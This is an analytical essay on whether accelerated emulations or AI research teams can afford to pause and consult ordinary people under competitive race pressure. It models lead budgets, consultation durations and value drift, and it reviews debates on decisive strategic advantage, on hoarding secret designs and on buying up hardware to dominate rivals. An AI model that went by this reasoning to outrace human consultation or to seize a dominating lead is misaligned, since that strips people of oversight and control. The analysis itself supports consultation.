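# When accelerated minds could afford to wait for ordinary people: the conditions under which the race argument fails

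## Fast minds and the argument that they cannot wait

An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. To make one, scientists would have to preserve a brain, slice it, scan the slices finely enough to trace the connections between neurons, and run a working model of the whole brain on a computer. Nobody has come close to doing this, but economists and philosophers have written about emulations since the 1990s, largely because software, unlike a brain, can be copied, stored, and run on faster hardware.

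An accelerated team is a group of emulations or AI researchers that thinks many times faster than human beings. Its speed-up factor, *k*, is the number of years of thinking each member does in one calendar year. Subjective time is time as the members experience it, and equals calendar time multiplied by *k*. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy staffed by emulations, Hanson (2016) takes a thousand times human speed as typical and expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. At *k* = 1,000, each member does about six weeks of thinking in an hour, nearly three years in a day, and about nineteen years in a week.

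Such speeds are hypothetical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody yet has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, let alone a human one. It roughly estimates that the first human emulations would run at between one and five times human speed, because thousands of processors would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain activity. At *k* = 5, a team that waits a week loses five weeks of thinking time, which is much like an office waiting for a slow client, but the difficulty grows with *k*.

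The post also predicts that AI will match human abilities before emulations arrive, so the first accelerated teams may well consist of AI systems that do research. People in the field already treat the two as alternatives. The 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to emulate alignment researchers, the people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and then run them faster. It compares this plan with OpenAI's proposal for an automated alignment scientist and notes that a copy of a person might come with much better assurance about its values than a language model does. Evidence from AI companies applies to emulations only by analogy, partly because an AI system has no human original whose values it initially shared, and because different things limit its speed.

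### Why a fast team would ask slow people

Consultation means putting a decision to ordinary people and waiting for their answer before acting. If a team at *k* = 1,000 reports to its sponsors once a month, its members live through about 83 years between reports. Hanson expects emulations to become set in their ways, and to retire, within a few subjective centuries, which at this speed is a few calendar months. A sponsor who met the team quarterly could find most of the staff replaced each time.

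Over such stretches the team may undergo value drift, a gradual change in what a mind or a population of minds cares about, whether or not anyone wanted it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, names ordinary growth, learning, mental enhancement and new ideas as ways an emulation's character could change even if its code were copied without error. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, mentions the fear that copies of one emulation will come to differ in their values as their experiences differ, and proposes regularly replacing them from a saved original. The team could also check for drift by consulting the people outside, who will have aged only a month while the team aged a lifetime, and so will still hold roughly the values the team started with.

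Consulting people outside works only if they can follow the question. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that the insiders of a sped-up virtual society might slow down to talk and pass on information at a digestible rate, but that intelligent interaction would soon become impossible. If so, consultation would fail even without rivals. But the paper describes a whole society that evolves and grows more intelligent. A team of emulated people who had a defined job and checked in often would have much less to explain each time. The objection is therefore strongest when consultation is rare.

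The members also don't have to live through the wait. Emulations could change speed by changing hardware, as Hanson notes, so a team could send its question, pause, and resume when the answer came, without drifting in the meantime. Calendar time would still pass, which matters if someone else was using it.

### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that a team which waits for slower people will be overtaken by rivals that do not, so no team can afford to wait. It rests on five premises:

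1. Consulting costs calendar time.
2. Rivals exist that do not consult.
3. Those rivals gain ground during each pause.
4. Ground gained becomes power over the slower team.
5. Nothing else protects the slower team.

Together, the five premises imply that a team that consults will end up under the power of one that did not, and that its consultation will then have decided nothing. The argument needs all five. A team can weaken premises 1 and 3 by asking shorter questions or doing other work while it waits, but it still loses some time whenever its next step depends on the answer. Most of the dispute is about premises 2, 4 and 5.

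Automated software repair already faces a similar pressure. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), once a system can patch a flaw in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck, and people remove the step.

### Bostrom and Shulman on competition

The worry is based on two older papers about what happens to any practice that people value but that puts its practitioners at a competitive disadvantage. Neither paper is about consultation.

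Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution tends towards things worth having, and offers two scenarios in which it does not. In one, emulations outsource their mental functions to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually managing their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient and lose out to competitors over time. The world ends up with a great deal of intelligent machinery and possibly nobody conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, friendship, art and play no longer help anyone to survive or reproduce.

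A single country or company could try to protect such things within its own borders. Bostrom's reply, which is the race argument in general form, is that selection would reappear among the countries or companies, and those that maximised output would outperform those that did not. This could happen quickly if minds can copy themselves at will. A power that expects to lose may also drop practices that put it at a disadvantage before any rival has overrun it. Accelerated teams could likewise abandon consultation because each expected to be overtaken, even if none had been.

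Bostrom sees only one reliable way out of the race, which he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can fend off any threat to its supremacy. A world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it can keep inefficient practices that it values, but nobody is left to correct it if it goes wrong.

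Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against thinking the bad outcomes are the default. His paper also gives a reason to doubt the premise that nothing else protects the slower party (premise 5). If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, less efficient agents might bargain their way into the winning coalition during a conflict and be safe afterwards.

Shulman describes an economic mechanism. Once emulations can do human jobs, their owners will keep copying them as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent. Copying lowers wages and raises rents until a copy earns only enough to rent its computer. At that point, "even a modest productivity advantage" allows a new lineage (the copies descended from one original) to outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that live on their wages can no longer pay for the computers they run on.

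In Shulman's argument, the advantage comes from emulations' willingness to be deleted. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's task, then delete that copy and start a fresh one, which might multiply output severalfold on short jobs. An owner could also try out training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for lineages whose members accept this treatment for the sake of shared aims, and he expects them to dominate an unregulated market. A government could forbid the practice, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a country without the ban might soon outgrow the rest, and other countries might drop their own bans to prevent that. Competition could also force everyone to adopt software changes that raise output at some risk to sanity or values. Like Bostrom, Shulman makes an exception for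 a singleton. The abstract of his talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the analysis to other software able to replace human labour.

This makes premises 3 and 4 stronger than they are in ordinary business, where a firm five per cent less productive than its neighbour can survive for decades. But the argument applies less directly to consultation than it seems to. Shulman's winning lineages get more work out of each rented machine, whereas a team that waits for an answer loses calendar time. If the team can return its machines while it waits, it stops paying rent, and its only disadvantage in the market is late delivery. If it must pay full rent on idle machines, even modest amounts of consultation could price it out.

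Both papers assume an economy that does not exist, and history offers evidence for and against the race argument. The best precedent for it is farming, which Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses as the main example of a change nobody chose. Farmed land fed more people than foraging did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to leave, die or take up farming themselves, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. But many practices survive in the modern world despite putting societies at a disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks hurts them economically, yet no rival has taken them over. Assadi suspects that this situation is temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence for now, and technology usually changes before competition can eliminate such practices.

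A group could also lose without being conquered. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related argument that present-day AI could erode human influence over the economy and other social systems through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile machine.

### Four ways the argument can fail

The race argument needs all its premises, so it fails for a team if any one of them is false. Each of four conditions would make a premise false.

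A long lead makes premise 4 false. A team's lead, *L*, is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A follower that works through the leader's pauses gains ground, but as long as the pauses use up less than the lead, it is still behind and has not turned that ground into power.

An agreement to hold a common pace makes premise 2 false. The rivals are still there, but they wait too.

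A short transition window also counts against premise 4. The window is the period between the first accelerated teams and a settled order in which speed no longer decides who holds power. A small advantage needs time to grow into a large one, so if the window ends soon enough, a rival's extra days of work may never lead to domination. But a window that is short in calendar time can be long for accelerated minds. Hanson's rough extrapolation from earlier economic eras puts the age of emulations at a year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years at the speed he treats as typical, and that is ample time for values to drift.

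Premise 5 is false where technology favors defense, because a slower-growing party can then hold its position against a faster-growing one and let the others race.

These conditions partly overlap with Assadi's. Assadi asks how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and finds three possibilities: a world government that bans the practices driving the competition, multilateral coordination strong enough to do the same without a central authority, and a strong defensive advantage. The paper then uses these three to derive a lower bound on the probability of failure. Any of them would make escape possible but not guarantee it. A world government could still choose badly, and a team freed from its rivals could still act without consulting anyone.

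Multilateral coordination is the agreement condition on a larger scale. Assadi's small example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers themselves limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them daily and policed the arrangement. There is no sharp line between such coordination and government. Assadi cannot say, for example, whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s. Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers both coordination and government, since it includes a stable alliance of leading powers.

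Bostrom and Assadi disagree about defence. Bostrom thinks a local power that puts other things ahead of growth will eventually be marginalised. Assadi replies, in effect, that this depends on whether anyone can reach it, and suggests the example of the Andaman Islanders, whose foraging life lasted because farmers had no ships that could cross to them. Bostrom himself distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. A party can lose what it has, or it can keep what it has while its share of the world shrinks towards nothing. Strong defences prevent the first but do little about the second. A team that aims to stay loyal to the people it works for might accept a shrinking share, but one that hopes to shape the wider future could not.

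Assadi does not list a long lead or a short transition as a separate condition, because his question covers the whole future. On that scale, staying ahead for a year does not count as an escape unless the year ends in one of his three conditions. He does treat a very large lead as one possible route to world government, through conquest. But a leader that only wants time to consult does not need to conquer anyone. It has to stay ahead until a more durable arrangement takes over, and whether it can do that while waiting for answers depends on how long the answers take and how far behind the nearest rival is.

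## How much consultation a lead can pay for

How long a leader can wait without losing its lead depends on whether its rival is slower or only started later. If the rival is slower, the leader gains ground whenever it works, so it can keep taking pauses for as long as the difference in speed lasts. A rival that started later but works just as fast gains ground in every pause, and the leader can't regain it by returning to work. The formulas for these two cases come from this reference's own simple model, in which rivals never pause and work lost in a pause stays lost.

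### When only the leader is fast

Suppose the leader has speed-up factor *k* and its rival runs at speed *r*, where *r* = 1 is ordinary human speed. The leader works for a fraction *f* of the year, its working share, and waits for answers the rest of the time. It then does *f* × *k* years of thinking in a calendar year, while the rival does *r* years. The leader stays ahead as long as

*f* × *k* > *r*

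which means that it can wait for any share of its time below 1 − *r*/*k*.

At *k* = 100, a leader with an unaccelerated rival could spend almost 99% of its time waiting, because it could match the rival's year of work in less than four days. Against a rival at *r* = 50, the same leader must work more than half the time, and at *r* = 90 it can wait only a tenth of the time.

The formula also determines how often the team can ask questions. Suppose each answer takes two days. Against an unaccelerated rival, the team could work for two and a half hours, which is about ten subjective days, then ask a question and wait. It would be idle about 95% of the time and still do almost five times as much work as the rival. Against a rival at *r* = 50, it would have to work at least two days for every two days of waiting, so it would have to do at least 200 subjective days of work between questions.

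All this assumes that thinking time turns into progress at a fixed rate. But experiments, chip deliveries and factory construction take calendar time however fast the researchers think, so a team that thinks 100 times as fast as people (*k* = 100) may progress much less than 100 times as fast. The values used for *r* and *k* should therefore be speeds of progress rather than speeds of thought.

Present-day figures are far lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. A company moving at twice a rival's speed could spend up to half its time waiting without falling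 behind, but at 1.3 times the rival's speed it could spend less than a quarter. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, and competitors also use AI for research, so Anthropic's advantage over them is presumably smaller.

### When the rival follows the same path

A leader's nearest rival is unlikely to stay slow, because it is probably building the same kind of team. Suppose the rival reaches every level *L* months after the leader did, and speeds up at each level just as the leader did. If the leader stops all work for two weeks, its lead shrinks by two weeks. If it stops a quarter of its work for two weeks, and the rest is as useful as before, its lead shrinks by half a week.

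The leader cannot spend the whole of *L*. It will want to keep a margin, since it does not know exactly how close the rival is, and it will lose some of its lead anyway through theft, departing staff and copied results. The rest sets a limit on consultation:

number of pauses ≤ (*L* − margin − months lost to leaks) ÷ (pause length × share of work that must stop)

With a six-month lead, a two-month margin and one month lost to leaks, the leader has three months left for consultation. If each pause lasts two weeks, or half a month, that allows 6 pauses when all work stops and 24 when only a quarter stops.

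The result is sensitive to *L*. With a lead of three months, the same margin and leaks leave no time for a pause, while a lead of twelve months allows 18 full pauses. A leader with a slow rival can wait for a certain share of every year, but a leader with a fast follower can wait only three months in total, whether the transition window lasts one year or five, unless its lead grows again.

The speed-up factor does not appear in this second formula. At *k* = 100, a two-week pause uses up nearly four years of the leader's thinking time, but a six-month lead gives it fifty years, and the ratio is the same as at *k* = 1. Speed can still affect the result through the margin, because two months at *k* = 100 is nearly 17 years of research, and a leader might feel safe with less. If five subjective years were enough, the margin would shrink to 18 days and the leader could take eight full pauses instead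 of six. But 18 days leaves little room for a mistake about where the rival stands.

But *k* still matters a great deal, because consultation is meant to catch value drift before it has gone far. At *k* = 100, six pauses spread over a year come nearly 17 subjective years apart. Even if the whole team suspends itself during each pause, its members live through about twelve and a half years between one answer and the next question. At *k* = 5, the top of the range predicted for the first human emulations in the LessWrong post on emulation, the same six pauses would come ten subjective months apart, which many company boards would consider normal.

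### How long real consultations take

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Most formal public consultations take much longer than a day.

The best data on deliberation by randomly selected citizens come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which covers 289 cases up to October 2019. In each case, a public authority asked the participants to discuss a question face to face for at least a day. The slowest kind that produced a single set of recommendations was the citizens' assembly, in which about 90 people on average met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. These averages come from only six assemblies, in Canada and Ireland. Citizens' juries, with about 34 members, met for 4.1 days over five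 weeks. Consensus conferences, which usually dealt with new technology, the environment or health, brought together about 16 people for four days over two weeks. The quickest of the common forms was the deliberative poll, in which a larger sample learned about an issue, discussed it and answered a survey in 1.6 days on average.

These figures exclude recruitment and preparation. The OECD found that preparation often took at least ten weeks and most processes took six or seven months in total. The authority then needs time to respond. In 2014 the Melbourne People's Panel met six times over four months to discuss the city's ten-year budget, and the council spent another seven months considering the panel's recommendations.

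An accelerated team could shorten some of this. If it took the council's place, it could do seven months of considering in about two days at *k* = 100, and it could write the briefing papers almost at once. Assemblies spread their meetings over many weekends partly so that organisers can find extra experts and prepare information the members have asked for, and a fast team could do much of that overnight. If the members could leave their jobs and meet every day, the average assembly would take less than three weeks. But they would still read the papers, listen to each other and change their minds at human speed. A handbook that the OECD cites recommends 50 to 200 pages of background for a citizens' jury.

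Public-input exercises on AI have used the quicker forms. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India joined an online forum on AI agents, where they received briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names six companies that took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Meta's results page, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, is dated 17 March 2026, about four months later. The Stanford lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation that the lab held a month before the forum. The lab polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups. Stanford (2026) did not publish the full report on another Meta forum from November 2025, about wearable AI devices, until June 2026.

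Online surveys can take less of each participant's time. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. If everyone had started at once, they could probably have finished within a day. Fieldwork usually takes longer, because organisers have to find the right mix of people. JUST Capital (2025), a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, took seven weeks, from 27 September to 14 November 2025, to collect the data for a report on attitudes to AI. The work included focus groups and interviews with executives as well as a survey of over 2,000 American adults.

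The table shows the results of the second formula for these durations, with the same three months available. A month is four weeks, a deliberative poll takes a two-day weekend, and the online ranking exercise is assumed to take one day.

| Consultation | Calendar time | Affordable if all work stops | Affordable if a quarter stops | Subjective time at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, first to last meeting | 47 weeks | 0 | 1 | 90 years |
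| Typical process with recruitment and preparation | 6–7 months | 0 | 1–2 | 50–58 years |
| AI agents forum, event to results page | 4 months | 0 | 3 | 33 years |
| JUST Capital's data collection | 7 weeks | 1 | 6 | 13 years |
| Citizens' jury | 5 weeks | 2 | 9 | 10 years |
| Consensus conference | 2 weeks | 6 | 24 | 4 years |
| Deliberative poll | 2 days | 42 | 168 | 7 months |
| Online ranking exercise | 1 day | 84 | 336 | 3 months |

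The last column also gives the shortest subjective time that a team at *k* = 100 can leave between consultations when its rival is at *r* = 50, because under the first formula the team has to work at least as long as it waits. Against an unaccelerated rival, the team could hold even a citizens' assembly every year, work for the five weeks left over, and still do almost ten years of thinking for every year of the rival's.

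The short consultations in the table seem to take little time partly because the preparation happens beforehand. If organisers need ten weeks to prepare a weekend poll, a team at *k* = 100 lives through 19 years between proposing the question and hearing the answer, and the question may no longer be the right one by then. Keeping a panel on call would avoid most of this delay. The OECD found two ongoing panels, both in the Toronto area, whose members met for 11 days over two years and advised on whatever questions the authority sent them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes repeated online dialogues that the organisation planned to turn into "a standing global infrastructure" in 2026. An accelerated team with a panel like this would have to wait for recruitment only once, and after that only for briefing and discussion.

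### Some consultation and continuous consultation

A leader with a six-month lead has time for some consultation. It is harder to say whether it has time for enough to count as continuous, because nobody knows how fast an accelerated team's values would drift. National elections offer a rough standard. Many countries hold them every four or five years, and few people would say that voters had continuous control over a government that held them every 17 years.

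At *k* = 100, consulting once every four subjective years means consulting about every 15 days, or about 25 times in a calendar year. If the leader can give up three months of its lead, each consultation can use at most three and a half days. A weekend poll with a standing panel fits within that limit, but a consensus conference fits only if three quarters of the work can continue during it. Consulting once every subjective year means 100 consultations, each using less than a day of the lead. At *k* = 1,000, the speed that Hanson treats as typical, even consulting once every four subjective years requires 250 consultations in a calendar year. That leaves about eight hours for each, and the shortest process on the OECD's list is a one-day meeting.

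A longer lead allows more consultations, but it does not make people answer any faster. At *k* = 100, a team that asks a question on Friday and gets its answer on Sunday evening waits about 200 subjective days. If the team suspends itself while it waits, it loses the whole weekend from its lead. If it keeps working, it keeps most of its lead, but it will have had half a subjective year to move on by the time the answer arrives.

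Against a slow rival, a team can suspend itself for every question and ask again after a week or two of its own time, which comes close to ordinary supervision. A team with a fast follower can do that only for short consultations, and only until its lead runs out. Six consultations 17 subjective years apart would be more like occasional constitutional referendums. They could still stop a team that had drifted a long way, if the people consulted could recognize the drift and the team still accepted their answer, but they would do little about drift that the team had already built into its plans.

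### Three ways to stretch the budget

**Asking only about irreversible choices.** A team might make thousands of decisions a year but only a handful that nobody could undo, such as releasing a technology to the public or handing control of a weapon to a machine. If it put only those to a vote, it might need to pause only six times a year.

But someone has to decide which choices are irreversible, and only the team is fast enough to review them all. If its values have drifted, it may misclassify some without meaning to. Value drift also happens mostly through small steps that the team could reverse but never does. And a choice that is easy to undo at first may be very hard to undo two weeks later, once a team at *k* = 100 has spent about four years of its own time building on it.

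Whoever runs a consultation already has a lot of control over the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants reviewed, and acknowledged that this choice shaped their feedback. It then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Those decisions may have been reasonable, but participants could influence only what OpenAI had asked them about. A team could reduce this problem by letting outsiders call consultations, or by holding some on fixed dates regardless of what it was working on, though both would use up part of the saving.

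**Continuing other work during the wait** raises the budget in the worked example from 6 pauses to 24. The share of work that must stop can be very small, as estimates of Anthropic's recent delays show.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of Anthropic's work had stopped, six weeks would have used up half of a three-month lead, but its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the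 delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is right, the pause reduced Anthropic's lead by only about 6% of the pause's length.

Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will follow once rapid self-improvement begins. As in the worked example, six two-week waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of the transition and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is this short because researchers can keep working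 with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This result does not depend on Häggström's assumption of six generations, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Lifland and Häggström both want AI development to slow down, so a wait that barely delays it achieves little for them. A team that wants to consult, however, needs only the decision to wait and would like everything else to go on. For that team, a six-week wait that sets its work back by only three days is well worth it, and the leader could take 28 of them without losing its lead. But only eight six-week waits fit in a year if they are taken one after another. The 24 two-week pauses in the worked example would likewise fill nearly the whole year, so the team would almost always be waiting for an answer to something.

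Some questions would delay more of the team's work, though, because the more a decision matters, the more other work probably depends on it. A question that holds up no work may not be worth asking. The team's knowledge also changes while it waits. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) would let AI developers keep training new models while they test the last one, partly because ideas pile up during a ban on training and developers then apply them all at once. The same could happen to an accelerated team. If three quarters of its members kept working through a two-week consultation at *k* = 100, they would have nearly four years of new results by the time the public answered a question based on the old ones.

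Between real consultations, the team could use a computer model of public opinion to predict what people would say. The model could produce predictions as fast as the team could enter questions, so the team would hardly have to wait. If the team left the model unchanged, its predictions would not shift as the team's own views did.

OpenAI's exercise offers some evidence on how well this might work. The company had an AI model apply its written rules for model behavior to rank the same answers that participants had ranked. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The model was not asked to imitate the public, and one built to do so might do better. But the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These errors do not cancel out, so a team that relied on such a model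 would go wrong in the same direction each time, which is a kind of value drift.

OpenAI also tried using an AI model to propose changes to the rules based on the participants' answers. The model missed a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that a human researcher found. OpenAI never took its final proposals back to the participants, and acknowledged that only asking people directly would show whether it had understood them.

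People's opinions are hardest to predict when they have not yet thought about the question. Participants in the forum on AI agents were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but in discussion they were open to it if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. At a one-day deliberative poll on traffic in La Plata, Argentina, the share of participants who strongly disagreed that public officials care what people like them think fell from 60% to 20%. A model given only their earlier opinions would probably have missed both changes. An accelerated team would constantly face questions that nobody outside the team had considered.

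A team could still use such a model if it checked the model against real consultations. Each time the panel met, the team could include some questions the model had already answered and compare the answers. If they matched, the team could rely on the model for similar questions until the next meeting. If they did not, the team would have to review the decisions it had made on the model's advice. At *k* = 100 with six meetings a year, some of those decisions would be more than a decade old.

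## How one team's lead grows or is lost

How many times a leader can pause to consult ordinary people and still stay ahead depends on the size of its lead, which can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to consultation. The leader may move further ahead every month if better emulations help it build still better ones, but its rivals may catch up before it has consulted anyone if its secrets leak.

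Most of the literature on this subject is about decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. Bostrom defined the term in 2014, and later authors have mostly argued about whether anyone is likely to gain such a lead. A team that only wants time to consult needs a smaller lead, but the same forces determine whether it gets either.

### Engineers who improve their own emulations

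Shulman contributed a guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), to a blog debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might improve. The post starts at the moment when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than employing a human one. Before then, a project has to recruit people with rare skills. Afterwards, the only thing it can run short of is computing hardware, because it can run a copy of one of its own engineers at high speed until the copy has mastered a new field, then duplicate that copy many times.

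Shulman describes the project with three quantities. Its knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design. Its hardware, *h*, is fixed in the short run. Its efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge then grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Suppose the project has 10,000 units of hardware and each runs one researcher. In a year the researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. If that doubles efficiency, the same hardware can run 20,000 researchers, who will do the next 10,000 researcher-years in six months. The pace after that depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, the doublings come at regular intervals. They speed up if it takes less than twice as much and slow down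 if it takes more.

Extra hardware speeds all of this up in proportion, and Shulman expects the project to get a lot of it. A government could hand over much of its country's server capacity, enough to run many millions of copies. Shulman thinks millions of excellent engineers should make much more progress, even with diminishing returns, because a few thousand human engineers, many of them less able, were making substantial progress before the copies existed. A private project could sell music, books and games online anonymously, or approach a few dozen billionaires in secret. But Shulman expects governments to seize the technology as soon as they hear of it.

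Suppose the leader has *R* times as much hardware as its follower, and both get the same efficiency from the same knowledge. The equation then implies that the lead grows by *R* − 1 months for every month that both work, however explosive the growth is. With twice the follower's hardware, the leader gains a month per month, and with equal hardware it gains nothing. Self-improvement widens the gap in knowledge, but a follower with equal hardware will make the same progress at the same pace when it reaches the same point, so the gap in calendar time stays the same unless the leader has something the follower can't get later.

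A team might extend its lead by buying up hardware. In a comment during the debate, Shulman imagined the first emulations buying much of the world's existing hardware and running on it at high speed. A team that arrived six months later could still discover the same ideas, but it would find fewer computers for sale.

### Leaks, trade and small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the authors' comments. Hanson's emulation scenario has many more competitors than Shulman's. He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. When one succeeds, even with an emulation too expensive to be useful, he expects money to pour into the others. He can't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the others to copy the successful method quickly. He finds it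 hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

Hanson also expects the lead to change hands. The first project to make a faithful emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell one might not be the first to make them really cheap. He expects some large savings early on, but thinks most of the gains will come from many small improvements. He lists dependence on a few crucial choices among the factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A project can get far ahead of the others by guessing right on one big question, whereas the effects of thousands of small choices tend to average out.

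Leaks are also on the list, and Hanson thinks they are the main reason past leads stayed small. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson's example of a team that improved its own tools is Douglas Engelbart's, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to use computer tools to help build better ones. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed, while other people went on to develop the same ideas.

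Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion", objecting that it overlooks opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs the leader $20 an hour to run, and customers would pay $100 an hour for the same work. Each hour the engineer spends on the leader's own research costs the leader $100 in lost sales, which is what a rival would pay to hire the engineer. The leader is richer than its rivals, but it gets no more research per dollar than they do, and anyone else with money can invest in research.

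Shulman replied that this works only if the leader rents its emulations out. If it keeps the design to itself, rivals cannot hire emulated engineers, and the leader gets far more research per dollar than they do. The leader would also have good reason not to sell early, because it could not rely on the law to stop others from copying the design. Yudkowsky pointed out that many firms sell services without releasing their source code, so a leader might earn money and still keep the design secret.

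Hanson is right if the design is for sale or several firms have it, and Shulman is right for as long as one project keeps it secret, so they mostly disagree about how long the secret would last. Shulman noted that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months or years. He attributed the leaks from the Manhattan Project to scientists who sympathised with the Soviet Union, and said that secrets had been safer from Nazi Germany. A workforce copied from a few loyal people might leak less than a human one. Hanson doubted this because twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions, and value drift among the copies is another reason to doubt it.

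Hanson's estimate makes world domination look unlikely, but a year's lead would still give a team time for many short consultations. James Miller, an economist who also contributed to the debate, saw this use for a lead. He feared that the American and Chinese armed forces would both take large risks to be first, although both would prefer that everyone slow down. He hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to win and the US military would think it had time to go slowly. He doubted that this would happen, given how fast China was growing.

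### Ideas that a project keeps to itself

By 2019 many people in the field expected AI to develop gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many concluded that no single project would get far ahead, because it would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast but rejected this conclusion. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

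Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he considers the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones together. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. The comparison is rough, partly because an army sent 30 years into the past would soon run out of fuel and spare parts.

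Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show how a project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoard and everything published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries. It also discovers things slightly faster than the others, so its hoard grows faster.

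The team has to keep its hoarded ideas secret, and faster research could make this easier. Kokotajlo claims that research may become 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and successful spying become only a little more common, because they still depend on people working in companies and governments. A secret that once had to last 30 years would then have to last only three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. The team would also have to forgo selling its best ideas, but AI companies have already gone years without a profit. In 2019 DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

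In Kokotajlo's main scenario, a project starts a year ahead and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in that period.

Christiano objected that a project couldn't afford to hoard its technology. Companies let others use their technology because the payments fund more research. A project that refuses to sell gives up that money and falls behind competitors that sell and reinvest. In an economy growing this fast, the loss would mount up quickly. A backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor compared with its rivals' backers three years later. He agreed, however, that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, because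 it can fund a secret project by taxing everyone who does sell.

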